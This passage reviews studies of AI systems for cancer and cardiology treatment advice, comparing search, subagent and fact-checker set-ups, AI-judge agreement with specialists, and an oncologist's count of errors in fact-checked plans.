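In the three AMIE studies that used the loop, doctors rated the revised answers but not the drafts. The evidence for the loop itself comes from the small tests that two of the teams ran when choosing a method.

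The cardiology test relied on one specialist's view of five cases. In the oncology test, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the loop higher grades on most criteria than simpler methods, including a single answer with search results. Palepu and colleagues later compared Gemini's ratings of the loop's answers with the specialists'.

| Criterion | Favourable, Gemini | Favourable, specialists | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
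| Follows the standard of care | 96% | 75% | 0.47 |
| Not harmful | 72% | 76% | 0.23 |
| Chemotherapy after surgery | 52% | 77% | 0.01 |
| No demographic bias | 8% | 97% | −0.79 |
| No hallucinations | 94% | 97% | 0.81 |

Gemini and the specialists rated similar shares of the plans harmless, but their ratings of individual plans often differed. On chemotherapy, their agreement was no better than chance. A higher grade from Gemini is therefore weak evidence that specialists would have preferred the loop's answers to those from a single search.

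The original AMIE project offers some support for critique without search. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an AI judge preferred simulated consultations revised after one round of critique to unrevised ones. The judge's rankings of consultations matched a specialist's about as well as specialists' rankings matched each other. But AI played both roles in the consultations, and the comparison did not include doctors' ratings.

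### Fact checking on 72 real cases

In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a final check more directly and with newer models. They used the records of 72 patients from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, 18 at each of the four stages of breast cancer. Each system received a case summary and wrote a treatment plan.

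They tested seven set-ups. Four used a single model with different search tools or none. In the fifth, a main agent coordinated four subagents, which are separate runs of the model with their own instructions and search tools. The subagents covered drug treatment, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests.

The sixth set-up added a fact checker, which received the finished plan but not the earlier search results or reasoning. It searched for evidence, looked for errors and inconsistencies, and wrote the final version. This is close to the loop of search, critique and revision, except that one agent does all three. In the seventh set-up, the model decided which subagents to create, and the fact checker again wrote the final version.

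To grade the plans, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,147 criteria based on the cases and the oncologists' actual decisions, which the systems under test did not see. An AI judge then scored the plans against these criteria using the HealthBench formula. The totals below add up the published scores for drug treatment, surgery, radiotherapy and tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Set-up | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
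|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 0.524 | 0.492 | 0.405 |
| Web search | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.393 |
| PubMed abstracts | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.362 |
| PubMed with full articles | 0.545 | 0.504 | 0.399 |
| Four subagents | 0.519 | 0.465 | 0.469 |
| Four subagents and fact checker | 0.584 | 0.486 | 0.405 |
| Model's own choice of subagents, and fact checker | 0.581 | 0.513 | 0.431 |

Adding the fact checker to the four subagents raised the score by 0.065 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 0.021 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but lowered it by 0.064 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The highest score in the study has a standard error of 0.025, so even the larger changes could be partly due to chance.

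The benefit looks smaller when compared with web search alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.570 with only web search, 0.014 less than with four subagents and a fact checker. The version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with the fact checker scored slightly lower than the model without any tools. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding the fact checker erased the whole gain from dividing the work among subagents.

Almeida and colleagues suggest that weaker models have difficulty choosing when to search, which sources to rely on and how to apply them to a patient. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have over-corrected good plans, but the study does not count how many recommendations the fact checker fixed or made worse.

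The team ran fewer set-ups with the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of the cost. GPT-5.5 scored 0.527 without tools, 0.569 with web search, and 0.577 with its own choice of subagents and a fact checker. Web search again accounted for most of the gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.594 with the same subagents and fact checker, the highest score in the study. Its gain is uncertain because its published score for further tests without tools is exactly zero, which looks like an error.

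Gemini 3.5 Flash may have had an advantage because it also wrote the criteria. The criteria were based on the decisions of oncologists at a single clinic, and other specialists might have chosen different treatments.

One oncologist then checked every claim in ten of Gemini 3.5 Flash's plans, all from the set-up in which the model chose its own subagents. The fact checker had already reviewed these plans, yet the oncologist found 75 errors.

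| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong reason for a correct recommendation | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
| Real source that does not support the claim | 12 |
| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Incomplete reason | 5 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
| Invented source | 2 |

Checking each claim against its source should catch the 14 citation errors, but catching the 27 wrong or missing recommendations requires a judgement about the patient. The oncologist reviewed only the fact-checked plans, so the number of errors the fact check removed is unknown.

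The review took 15 hours and 45 minutes, or about an hour and a half per plan. Few doctors could spend that long on each patient. The cardiologists who revised their answers with AMIE's help seemed to avoid most of its errors, but they were comparing its answer with one they had already written. A doctor who starts from the AI's plan might miss more errors.
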